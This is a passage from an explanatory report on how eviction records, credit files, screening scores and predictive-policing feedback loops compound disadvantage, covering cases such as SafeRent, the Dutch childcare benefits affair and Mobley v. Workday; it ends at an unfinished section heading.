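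*Limiting Public Access to Eviction Records* (Network for Public Health Law, 2025) reports that about 85% of landlords review eviction records, and that such a record will "all but assure denial" of a rental application. Liao and colleagues tested the effect of a public record using a temporary law in Illinois. From May 2021 to March 2022, courts there sealed eviction cases as soon as landlords filed them, after which new filings became public again. The researchers obtained the sealed records for Cook County, which includes Chicago, and compared how tenants' lives changed after sealed and public filings.

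A commercial screening database contained only 0.4% of the sealed cases, compared with about 68% of the later public ones. Cases that courts sealed only after they had been public nearly always stayed in the database, which suggests that sealing a record does little once a company has copied it.

Tenants with public filings were 5.5 percentage points (19%) more likely to move within a year than those with sealed filings. They were also 3.1 percentage points (17%) more likely to be living with friends or relatives because of hardship. The difference in moves had faded after two years, but the difference in shared housing seemed to persist. Public filings did not make tenants more likely to use homelessness services, and those who moved went to slightly less poor neighbourhoods. Liao and colleagues detected no effect on credit scores, though they couldn't rule out large effects on debts in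 collection.

These effects are smaller than we would expect if a filing almost always led to denial. About a third of public filings never reached the database, which dilutes the estimates. If those filings had no effect, the increase in moving among tenants whose filings did appear would be 5.5 / 0.676, or about 8 points. The estimates also measure only the harm from the public record, not from losing a home.

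### Following one unpaid medical bill

Suppose Dana, an American renter, gets a $1,200 hospital bill she can't pay. She can leave it unpaid, or charge it to a credit card and fall behind on the card. Either debt would come from the same illness, but other institutions treat the two differently.

| Who uses the record | If Dana leaves the hospital bill unpaid | If she puts it on a card and falls behind | Evidence for this step |
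|---|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | Lists the debt after a year | Can list the late payment after 30 days | Well documented |
| Landlord | Often ignores it | Often treats it as irresponsible | Interviews, but no refusal rates |
| Car or home insurer | Must ignore it in many states | May charge more, except where state law forbids it | Common practice, but the cost of one debt is unclear |
| Employer | May see it, with her permission | May see it, with her permission | Weak evidence that it costs people jobs |

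In 2022 and 2023 the three national credit bureaus stopped listing medical debts that were under $500, less than a year old or already paid. A federal rule would have removed the rest, but a court struck it down in July 2025. These limits protect Dana only while the debt is recognisably medical. If she moves it to a card and misses a payment, the card company reports an ordinary late payment.

Insurers also use credit history. Many states follow a model law that requires insurers to disregard debts marked as medical, but it doesn't cover credit card debt from paying a hospital. California, Massachusetts and Hawaii go further and bar car insurers from using credit history. Elsewhere, insurers can defend the practice because credit history helps to predict claims. Employers' use of credit reports is harder to defend, since the reports don't seem to give them useful information about applicants,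 according to Herrine's *Credit Reporting’s Vicious Cycles*. Some states restrict employers' credit checks.

The evidence is weakest for the reverse link, in which a refusal worsens a person's credit file. In interviews by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, some people said that after a landlord refused them, they ran up credit card debt, which lowered their credit scores. One described paying for a hotel while waiting a month for a first pay cheque. These interviews show that a refusal can damage a credit file, but not how often this happens.

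None of these studies followed one debt through every step. But the landlord, the insurer and the employer can each consult the same file directly, so the debt from one illness can lead any one of them, or several, to treat Dana worse. Suppose each has a 20% chance of doing so, and that they decide independently. The chance that all three will is only 0.8% (0.2³), but the chance that at least one will is 49% (1 − 0.8³).

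### Which debts landlords forgive

Kiviat, Greene and Yoon studied why landlords overlook some bad records but not others. They interviewed 88 people in Durham, North Carolina, and San Jose, California, including small owners, property managers and executives at rental and tenant-screening companies. Landlords accept some imperfect records because an empty apartment earns no rent.

Small landlords mostly judged applicants case by case. They might phone someone to ask about a missed payment, and a persuasive explanation could excuse even a serious criminal record. Larger landlords mostly used algorithms. They also made exceptions, but set them in advance for "one category of person at a time", as Kiviat put it in an interview with Stanford Social Innovation Review.

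Both kinds of landlord were more forgiving when they thought an applicant was not at fault, had reformed, or had done something irrelevant to renting, such as driving drunk. Their views could change with public opinion. After the 2008 financial crisis, once people widely blamed foreclosures on predatory lending, landlords were less harsh on applicants who had lost homes to foreclosure.

Landlords were similarly sympathetic about medical debt. Screening companies told some large landlords that it helped to predict missed rent, but the landlords still left it out, according to Duke Law's *Professor Sara Sternberg Greene discusses the impact of negative records* (2025). The landlords were much more suspicious of credit card debt, though Greene points out that people often use cards to pay for medical emergencies, as Dana might.

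An algorithm can make an exception only for something the data record separately. A landlord might want to excuse tenants who were blameless in an eviction case, but if the data don't distinguish them from the worst tenants, the rule must excuse everyone or no one. According to a review of the study, published on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, landlords who used algorithms chose to excuse no one. One employee of a large landlord described turning away a parent of two whose debts came from leaving an abusive relationship. The employee believed that fair-housing law required the same screening for everyone.

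The review also argues that these exceptions tend to favour people whose troubles are familiar to executives. That is plausible, since student and medical debt are common among the well-off too. But interviews show how landlords explain their choices, not how many applicants from each group they accept. Case-by-case judgement has its own risks, because an applicant's chances may depend on how well they tell their story and whether the landlord identifies with them.

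### What SafeRent's score left out

The SafeRent score ran from 200 to 800 and relied heavily on credit history and eviction data, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports. Mary Louis scored 324, in the lowest quarter of that range. Her voucher could have justified an exception, but landlords couldn't adjust the score to account for it, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented her.

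Cohen Milstein says that housing authorities pay, on average, more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. At 73%, the authority would pay $1,460 of a $2,000 monthly rent and the tenant would pay $540. A tenant's unpaid card bills might help predict whether the tenant will pay the $540, but not whether the authority will pay its share. The case settled before a trial could test how well the score predicted anything about voucher holders.

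The settlement covered two overlapping groups of voucher holders whom Massachusetts landlords had refused because of their SafeRent scores. The first group included all voucher holders refused from 25 May 2021, and the second included Black and Hispanic voucher holders refused from 25 May 2020. Both periods ended when the court gave preliminary approval in April 2024. The court had already dismissed a separate consumer-protection claim against SafeRent.

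SafeRent agreed to pay $2.275 million, of which up to $1.175 million was for the rejected applicants. The court awarded the lawyers $1.1 million in fees and costs, and approved payments of $10,000 each to Mary Louis and Monica Douglas for representing the other applicants.

For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score or a recommendation to accept or decline a voucher holder unless civil-rights experts have validated the scoring model. Landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant doesn't have a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). SafeRent must teach its clients about the scores' limitations. It can still send them the background records, so a landlord may refuse a voucher holder after seeing the same debts in them without a score. The restriction on scores doesn't help poor renters who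 have no voucher.

### Herrine's two vicious cycles

Herrine argues that credit reporting can deepen inequality even when every entry is accurate and every score predicts well. Herrine concedes that modern credit reporting is the least discriminatory way of judging borrowers in history, and that it has made lending cheaper and faster. In the early twentieth century, credit agencies interviewed neighbours and bartenders and repeated rumours about people's politics and sex lives, whereas modern files deal mainly with debts and payments.

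One of Herrine's cycles occurs within lending. In a hypothetical case, 100 people with the same credit score each borrow $1,000 at 5% interest. Some repay on time and others miss payments, for random reasons, so their scores spread evenly from 350 to 800. For the next loan, the bank charges 2% to people who score 800 and 20% to people who score 350. The higher rate compensates the bank for a greater risk of default, but it makes the loan harder to repay. More of these borrowers miss payments, their scores fall again, and the next loan costs more.

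The size of this effect depends on the loan. Repaying $1,000 over ten months costs about $101 a month at 2% interest and $109 at 20%, and an $8 difference will seldom cause a default. On a $20,000 car loan over five years, the monthly payments are $351 and $530, a difference of $179.

In theory, a lender could stop the cycle by predicting how much each interest rate would add to the risk of default. The lender would then already expect the later defaults and have no reason to raise the rate again. Herrine doubts that lenders can predict this well enough for each borrower. Credit bureaus also lower a borrower's score after a missed payment, even if the high rate helped to cause it.

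The other cycle runs through landlords, insurers and employers. If a bad credit file raises someone's insurance price or loses them a job, they have less money to pay their debts, and their file gets worse. Herrine argues that credit history may be useful to insurers, but mostly as a sign that a customer's finances are unstable, and a higher price makes them more unstable. In Herrine's view, employers who use credit history impose a similar burden without gaining useful information.

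Herrine's model shows how a cycle could work, but doesn't measure how much of today's inequality it causes. Herrine traces most bad credit records to economic hardship, but in Bakker and colleagues' data, income and wealth left most of the racial gap in late payments unexplained. If habits and family obligations also matter, cheaper loans alone won't end the cycle. Herrine favours government redistribution of income and broader social insurance over relying on equal access to loans.

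### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Public bodies can also pass on suspicion, as the Dutch tax office did with parents who claimed childcare benefits. Between 2004 and 2019 it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, stopped their benefits and often demanded full repayment, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Many went bankrupt. The office particularly targeted families with dual nationality or a migrant background (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

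From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a model to score benefit applications for risk. The model had learned from applications the office had previously judged correct or incorrect, and one of its features was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the new applications with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials received no explanation of why the model had selected a case. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

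Officials used the model to help choose whom to investigate, but not to calculate how much parents had to repay. The tax office interpreted the law to mean that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs were not entitled to any benefit for that year. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this interpretation until October 2019.

Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered 90%, and the parents could document only €900 of their €1,000 share. They could then account for €9,900 of the costs. Under a proportionate rule, they would keep 90% of that amount, or €8,910, and repay €90. The all-or-nothing rule required them to repay the full €9,000, a hundred times as much.

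After a fraud team known as CAF investigated childminding agencies, the tax office stopped benefits for whole groups of the agencies' clients, including parents against whom it had no evidence. Officials also labelled some parents as guilty of "intent or gross negligence", which kept them from getting an ordinary repayment plan. The office has admitted that it gave 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had a second nationality.

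The wrongful accusations began years before 2013, so NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) exaggerates the model's role when it says that an algorithm caused the affair. Even without the model, the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families whom officials chose in other ways. A biased selection would have led mostly to unfair checks and small repayments if the rule had not existed. Together, the model and the rule made it more likely that an innocent mistake would ruin a family without Dutch nationality.

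### A fraud list and the debts that followed

The tax administration also kept a broader list, known as FSV, of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters. Staff used it until February 2020 in decisions unrelated to childcare. They could refuse someone a payment plan or debt relief because of an entry, even if nobody had established fraud. The administration also shared information from the list with other public bodies, though it is less clear how often they acted on it. In 2022 the Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €3.7 million over the list.

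The debts had wider effects than the list. By early 2024 the government had taken over or cancelled €887 million in debts and arrears, mostly owed by victims of the affair. About €160 million of that went to private creditors. Parents who owed the tax office thousands of euros had evidently also fallen behind on other bills, though some might have had debts anyway.

Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, which means that many of the affected families were dealing with more than one powerful agency. Some of these families might have lost their children for other reasons, so the number doesn't show how many removals the affair caused.

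### Official findings and the disputed number of victims

In December 2020 a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives published *Unprecedented injustice*, and the government resigned a month later. Ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part in the injustice, according to DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). In 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry found that the authorities had been "blind to people, blind to justice".

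By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The government had paid nearly all the recognised victims at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. About 14,740 of the recognised victims had failed an initial check and qualified only after a fuller assessment.

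The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not really victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If so, fewer than 24,000 of those recognised so far would be victims. The dispute is over whether the tax office wrote to parents to ask for evidence before stopping their benefits, because the government counted stopping a benefit without such a letter as biased treatment. Officials assumed that the office's record of letters was incomplete, so they believed parents who said they had received none. Government auditors later confirmed that a record of letters and replies existed, and found no reason to doubt it.

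The state secretary had already answered part of this criticism in March (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). A parent could also qualify because officials had applied the law too harshly or had wrongly alleged intent or gross negligence. Once assessors accepted that a letter was missing, they didn't look for other signs of bias. A parent who did receive a letter may therefore still be a victim, and only reassessing each case could establish the number. The government has ruled out reclaiming compensation, except from people who knowingly gave false information or should have known that they weren't entitled to it.

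The government has also had to decide which later losses the affair caused. By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had applied for extra compensation and about 3,300 had received it. If a parent had repaid less than €2,000 a year for only one or two years, officials did not automatically assume that the affair caused later troubles. But the same small debt can do much more damage to a family with no savings. Officials would assume the link if the parent had an income at or below subsistence level, had gone at least a year without getting the benefit back, or had lost it while still using childcare.

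In January 2025 a committee warned that compensating everyone could take 15 to 20 years (NL Times, *Benefits scandal compensation could take 20 years if gov't doesn't intervene*, 2025). The government then simplified the process and aimed to make every eligible parent a final offer by the end of 2027. By October 2026 that target was in doubt, according to a government letter (1848.nl, *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade*, 2026). The following month a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state was liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. In December three members of parliament asked the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

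### What happens without shared records

The best argument for sharing records is that decision makers must still decide without them, and may rely on cruder guesses. Suppose that half of a lender's customers have a 2% chance of default and half have an 18% chance, and that a default costs the lender the whole loan. To break even, a lender with shared records can charge the two groups about 2% and 22%, but a lender without them must charge everyone about 11%. Safe borrowers may then refuse to borrow, and if they all leave, the rate for the rest rises to 22%. Sharing records therefore helps safe borrowers, including those in groups that lenders would otherwise distrust. Riskier borrowers pay less when records are withheld, but only as long as enough safe borrowers stay.

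Lenders who have little information about an applicant, as with thin credit files, may also rely more on what they believe about the applicant's group. Liao and colleagues cite studies of laws that limit when employers can ask about criminal records. In those studies, some employers responded by discriminating against Black and Hispanic men in general, apparently because they could no longer tell who had a record. Sealing eviction filings could have a similar effect on renters. The Illinois law was in force too briefly to test this, so the benefits that Liao and colleagues found for tenants with sealed records don't account for any harm to other renters.

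The American Sociological Association's *Study Explores the Role of Landlords in Housing Discrimination* describes interviews with 157 landlords, in which larger landlords tended to use screening algorithms and smaller ones tended to rely on their own impressions. Informal judgement can help an applicant who has a good explanation for a bad record, but it also leaves more room for prejudice.

The argument for sharing is weaker when the records are mostly negative. Liao and colleagues note that tenant-screening reports usually include any eviction filing but not a history of paying rent on time. A single filing can count against a tenant even if they win the case. The recommendation from Louis's long-standing landlord did not change her score.

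## How decisions shape the data that later systems learn from

Institutions also create the records that their systems learn from. When a lender retrains its model, the new data come from loans that the old model approved. When a police force updates its crime forecast, many of the new incidents come from places where the old forecast sent officers. Researchers call this a feedback loop. Mathematical models show how a loop can preserve or enlarge an early mistake about a marginalised group, but there is much less evidence that this happens in working systems.

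### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender that rejects a loan applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because institutions record outcomes only for people they accept or investigate. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives the examples of a defendant denied bail and a job candidate who isn't hired. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists others in medical testing, child welfare and financial auditing.

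Selective labels make some mistakes last longer than others. Suppose ten groups of applicants would all repay 85% of the time, and a lender needs a rate of 80% to break even. The lender initially estimates 95% for five of the groups and 75% for the other five. It lends to the first five, sees more defaults than it expected and lowers its estimate to 85%. It refuses the other five, so it never learns that its estimate for them is too low. The only remaining mistakes are underestimates, which keep out borrowers who would have repaid.

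Retraining can make a model more extreme. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one kind of applicant, and all of them succeed. Retraining on those successes pushes the model to the most extreme setting possible, because the data contain no failures.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that never happen. An untested patient may still have the disease, but a loan that a bank never made can't be repaid or defaulted on. In both cases, selective labels limit what unfairness an institution can measure. A lender can calculate its selection rates and impact ratio from its decisions alone, but it can't directly check error-rate balance because it doesn't know how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

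One common response to missing outcomes is to estimate them. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes reject inference, in which a lender trains a model on accepted borrowers and treats its predictions for refused applicants as real outcomes. This works only if refused applicants would repay as often as accepted ones with the same recorded features. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018), standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail too. They typically give extra weight to accepted people who resemble the refused ones, which is impossible when a lender refuses everyone with a certain kind of file.

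Other institutions can supply some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* uses the fact that one decision maker might have accepted an applicant whom another refused. Blattner and Nelson similarly judged refused mortgage applicants by how they handled their other debts. Algorithmic monoculture makes this harder, because if every lender refuses the same people, no lender has a record that could show the others were wrong.

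### Patrols that go where police recorded crime

The best-known model of a feedback loop concerns software that decides where police patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represented the crime records of two districts as coloured balls in an urn. If district A has 60 recorded crimes and district B has 40, the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. Each day an officer draws a ball, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour. She records nothing from the district she didn't visit.

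Suppose first that crime is equally common in both districts, so that each should get half the patrols. After the next recorded crime, A's expected share of the balls is:

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.6

The same calculation applies after every later crime, so A's expected share stays at 60%. On average, the loop preserves the original imbalance without enlarging it. In any one city, the share drifts at first and then settles at a random value. If A starts with 60 balls and B with 40, A's final share has about a 95% chance of falling between 50% and 70%. If they start with 6 and 4, early chance events matter much more, and B has about a one-in-four chance of ending up with most of the patrols.

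Suppose that a system divides patrols between neighbourhoods A and B in proportion to the crimes that earlier patrols recorded in each, and that a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Based on these rates, B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or about 52%. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share instead tends towards 100%. Each visit to B adds slightly more recorded crime on average than a visit to A, the extra records lead to more visits, and nothing in the model stops the process.

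This takes a long time when the rates are so close. When A's records multiply by some number k, B's multiply by roughly k to the power 11/10. A's records must grow about 58-fold before B's catch up, and about 200-billion-fold before B gets 90% of the patrols. Patrols concentrate in one district much faster when the rates differ more or the system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, the urn was sending all patrols to the district with the most recorded incidents, although that district should have received only 57% of the patrols split between it and the runner-up.

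In this second version, B ends up with more records even though A started with more. In the long run, biased past records therefore matter less than how readily officers record crime today. If officers in B stop people for things they would overlook in A, the urn model counts the extra records as extra crime.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they come from both districts wherever the officer goes. If these reports count as much as the crimes officers find, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, which is above the correct 57% but far below 100%. The calculation assumes that residents of both districts report crime equally reliably.

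### Correcting for where the officers went

Under Ensign and colleagues' correction, the officer draws a second ball after finding a crime and records the crime only if the two balls have different colours. She therefore discards a larger share of the crimes she finds in the district she visits more often. The table shows the expected results of 1,000 patrols when the balls in the urn are split 60:40.

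| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 600 | 400 |
| Chance of finding a crime | 10% | 11% |
| Crimes found | 60 | 44 |
| Share of those crimes recorded | 40% | 60% |
| Crimes recorded | 24 | 26.4 |

The corrected records have the true ratio of 10 to 11, whereas the uncorrected ones would make A look more dangerous. A police force could also keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled places.

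The researchers tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, by filtering its input data. Across 300 simulated runs of a year each, the uncorrected forecasts fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the right shares. The corrected forecasts were still noisy but stayed around the right shares.

The correction adjusts for where officers look, but not for what they choose to record there. Ensign and colleagues assumed that officers find crime at its true rate in both districts, and they warn that the correction may fail if that is untrue. The correction also requires some visits to each district. A lender could similarly give more weight to borrowers from groups it seldom accepts, but it would have no data to weight if it accepted none of them. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studies a hiring algorithm that selects some candidates to learn about them.

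### Five kinds of feedback loop

Missing outcomes are only one way decisions affect later data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 24 papers and identified five kinds of feedback loop.

| Name of the loop | What the decision changes | Example from screening |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies | A college admits few members of a group, and fewer of them apply the next year |
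| Individual | What people do or are able to do | Students learn what a college requires and improve their qualifications |
| Feature | What the records show about a person | A borrower gets a loan, repays it and gains a higher credit score |
| Outcome | What happens after the decision | A lender charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely |
| Model | Which outcomes enter the training data | An employer learns about the skills of only the people it hires |

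One decision can start several feedback loops at once. Refusing someone a loan might discourage her from applying again, leave her credit file unchanged and deprive the lender of a useful record.

Discouraged applicants are especially easy to miss because their absence can make a selection process look fairer. Suppose an employer accepts 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.60. News of this spreads, and the next year 40 people from group B are discouraged from applying, five of whom the employer would have accepted. It now accepts 25 of the 60 who do apply, or 42%, and the impact ratio rises to 0.83. The employer passes the four-fifths rule even though it hired 25 people from group B instead of 30.

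Pagan and colleagues simulated a similar loop on an online platform that recommends content. In the simulation, people leave after one unsuitable recommendation, and newcomers tend to resemble the people already there. The group with less interest in the content fell from 504 of the 1,000 users to 89. The simulation shows how a group can nearly vanish from a system's data, but the researchers chose the rules, including how readily people leave.

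Feedback loops can also correct errors. In another of their simulations, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest, but the error shrank towards zero as the platform recorded what people clicked on. A lender can similarly learn that it underrated a borrower, but only after giving her a loan.

### When more lending lowers a group's scores

If refusals hide good borrowers, lending to more people from the group might seem an obvious remedy. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed that it can backfire. In their model, a borrower's credit score changes after the loan, and a default does more damage than a repayment does good. They set the gain from repaying at 75 points and the loss from defaulting at 150. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the expected change is:

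75p − 150(1 − p)

If a default lowers a borrower's credit score by twice as much as repayment raises it, loans to people with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying lower their scores on average. If a default also costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank breaks even only when the chance of repayment is 80%. A bank that cares only about profit would therefore stop lending before its loans started to lower a group's average score.

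Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 30 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 30 have a 70% chance and 40 have a 40% chance. A bank lends first to those most likely to repay. Profit in the table is in units of what the bank earns from one repaid loan.

| Number of people who get a loan | Bank's expected profit | Expected change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | +15.75 |
| 60 | 0 | +18 |
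| 90 | −60 | 0 |
| 100 | −80 | −6 |

The bank would choose 30 loans, but the group's average score would rise most with 60. A fairness rule might require the bank to lend to this group at the same rate as to a richer one. That rule helps the poorer group if the bank lends to 60% of the richer group, but lowers the poorer group's average score if it lends to more than 90%.

Liu and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to test how lending rules affect borrowers' later scores. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, lending to Black and white borrowers at equal rates lowered Black borrowers' average score. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent more cautiously to everyone, and equal rates did not lower it. Requiring the bank to approve the same share of Black and white borrowers who would repay did not lower the average in either case,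 although the researchers proved it can in other circumstances.

The case for such rules is stronger when a bank underestimates a group's creditworthiness, because some of the extra loans then go to good borrowers it has misjudged. That argument could apply to people with little credit history. It is weaker for Black borrowers as a whole, since Bakker and colleagues found that a widely used score understates their risk relative to that of white borrowers with the same score.

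The researchers also describe a more direct approach, in which the bank gives up a limited amount of profit and makes the loans that would raise the group's average score the most. In the example, a bank willing to give up a profit of 15 would make 60 loans. But the bank would have to predict how each loan would affect the borrower. The gains and losses of 75 and 150 points are also assumptions, and the model covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal doesn't lower the applicant's score.

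### How refusals keep credit files thin

Being refused a loan may harm applicants even if their credit score stays the same, because they miss a chance to build a credit record. In the earlier example of lending under uncertainty, noisy credit files led lenders to approve only 46 of every 100 reliable borrowers in group B, compared with 77 in group A.

Each approved borrower adds information to her file. Suppose that one repaid loan gives lenders as much information as her whole file did before, and that the errors in the two are independent. The variance of the noise then halves. After four such loans, it is a fifth of what it was, and a reliable borrower has about a 78% chance of approval, roughly the same as in group A.

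The 54 refused borrowers have no new repayment history, so if they apply to another lender that uses the same score and cutoff, it will refuse all of them again. They are as reliable as the other 46 and began with equally thin files, but an unlucky first score has kept them from demonstrating their reliability.

This mechanism probably matters most for recent immigrants and young people. It can't explain most of the gap between Black and white Americans' credit scores, since the two groups have similar numbers of accounts by age 30. Borrowers can also escape the loop if they find a lender that looks at other evidence.

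### A randomised test in Los Angeles

Much of the research on feedback loops consists of simulations, such as *FairSense* (2025), which tests a crime forecast on invented incidents. Policing is one of the few fields with experimental evidence. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 target areas, each 500 feet square, without knowing whether an algorithm or a human analyst had picked them. The algorithm picked the areas on randomly chosen days, and the analyst picked them on the rest.

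The racial and ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the target areas (p = 0.40). Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm had also picked places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

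These results count against the claim that the algorithm immediately made arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. They provide little evidence about feedback loops, because the trial alternated between the algorithm's and the analysts' maps within the same divisions. If patrols on one day distorted the crime records, both sets of maps could be based on those records the next. As Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, the trial did not examine where police would concentrate after long use of the algorithm.

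Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they counted arrests but not stops or searches that ended without one, and that they could not tell whether the usual pattern of arrests was itself biased. The algorithm used reports of burglary and car crime, which come mostly from the public. The researchers say pessimism may be warranted if a system instead learns from arrests or from offences that police have more discretion to pursue. Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol, which sold this kind of forecast.

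### What patrols did to later crime records

In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied PredPol in an American jurisdiction with more than a million residents. In November 2019 the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes the software used, which changed where it sent officers on the day shift. The software kept calculating the old target areas without showing them to anyone, so Jabri could compare areas officers had been told to patrol with similar areas they would have been told to patrol without the change.

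The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 target areas, with no sign that crime had moved to neighbouring areas. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise. Disparities between Black and white people grew in arrests for serious violent crime, because arrests of white people fell, and in arrests for traffic incidents, apparently because arrests of Black people rose.

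Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the software counts. If patrols prevent robberies in an area, the area will have fewer on record, and the software should eventually send officers elsewhere. If patrols lead to more traffic records, software that learned from those records would send officers back. In the urn model, patrols find crime but never prevent it, so the model leaves out the first possibility.

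Jabri's findings don't necessarily contradict the Los Angeles trial. Brantingham and colleagues compared an algorithm's target areas with an analyst's, whereas Jabri compared patrolled areas with similar ones that officers had not been told to patrol. Sending officers to a small area could increase racial disparities whether an algorithm or an analyst picks it.

In a simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues compared predictive policing with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends police to places with a lot of past crime. Both produced feedback loops, which supports the idea that algorithms are only part of the problem. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was fairer on average and more accurate, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some versions of the simulation, the loop sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of what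 earlier work on Oakland had found, so the direction of a loop has to be checked in each city.

Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and others that used only crimes victims had reported. The forecasts still overlooked districts where victims were less likely to go to the police. Using reports from the public can therefore reduce one kind of bias but introduce another, which leaves some communities with too little protection.

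Records from deployed systems show where forecasts have sent police. The Markup (2021) analysed PredPol forecasts for dozens of American cities, drawn from more than seven million that the news site Gizmodo had found exposed online. Baumann's thesis summarises the result as disproportionate targeting of Black and Latino neighbourhoods. But a map of forecasts can't show how much of this pattern came from a feedback loop and how much came from crime reports or biases that predated the software.

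To measure a feedback loop directly, researchers would have to follow a system through several rounds of decisions and retraining, and compare it with a version trained on data its own decisions had not shaped. None of these studies did so. In lending or hiring, researchers would also need outcomes for some people the system recommended refusing. A full test of Rotterdam's fraud model would similarly need outcomes for people nobody investigated.

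## Why law and oversight often miss the pattern

A person rejected by a hundred employers can sue any one of them, but American discrimination law seldom lets her challenge all the rejections together. She normally has to show that a particular practice at a particular employer put her group at a disadvantage.

A single employer may have too few applicants to reveal a disparity. A gap that could be due to chance among 50 applicants from each group may be unmistakable among 5,000. If those 5,000 are spread across 100 employers that use the same model, no single employer is likely to detect the gap. Merging the employers' records would reveal it, but could also hide disparities at individual positions, as it did at pymetrics. An investigator therefore needs records from many employers, sorted by position, and the employers' shared vendor is often the only company able to assemble them.

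### One applicant and more than 100 rejections

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American test case on a vendor's responsibility. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. A judge dismissed his first complaint in January 2024, partly because he had not identified a specific practice that caused a disparity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. He then filed a more detailed complaint.

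Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and that all of them rejected him (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). One job at Hewlett Packard allegedly had the same requirements as the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for another job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He also alleges that many employers required assessments or personality tests on which people with depression tend to do worse.

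In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's disparate-impact claims for race, age and disability to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they amount to a plausible claim. Workday argued that its tools varied between employers, so Mobley had not identified a single practice. Lin replied that rejections across so many industries plausibly pointed to a common component. She compared them to one employer rejecting more than 100 qualified applicants like Mobley. This comparison allowed a claim about many employers to proceed under a law that usually deals with one employer.

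Mobley's rejections were enough to start a case, but they would be weak evidence at a trial. If employers reject 98% of applicants for each job, an average applicant who applies for 100 jobs has a 13% chance of being rejected for all of them. If employers reject 95%, the chance is 0.6%. Any weakness in Mobley's résumé would also count against him each time he applied. To prove a disparate impact, he would need results for many applicants of different races and ages.

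### When a vendor answers for its model

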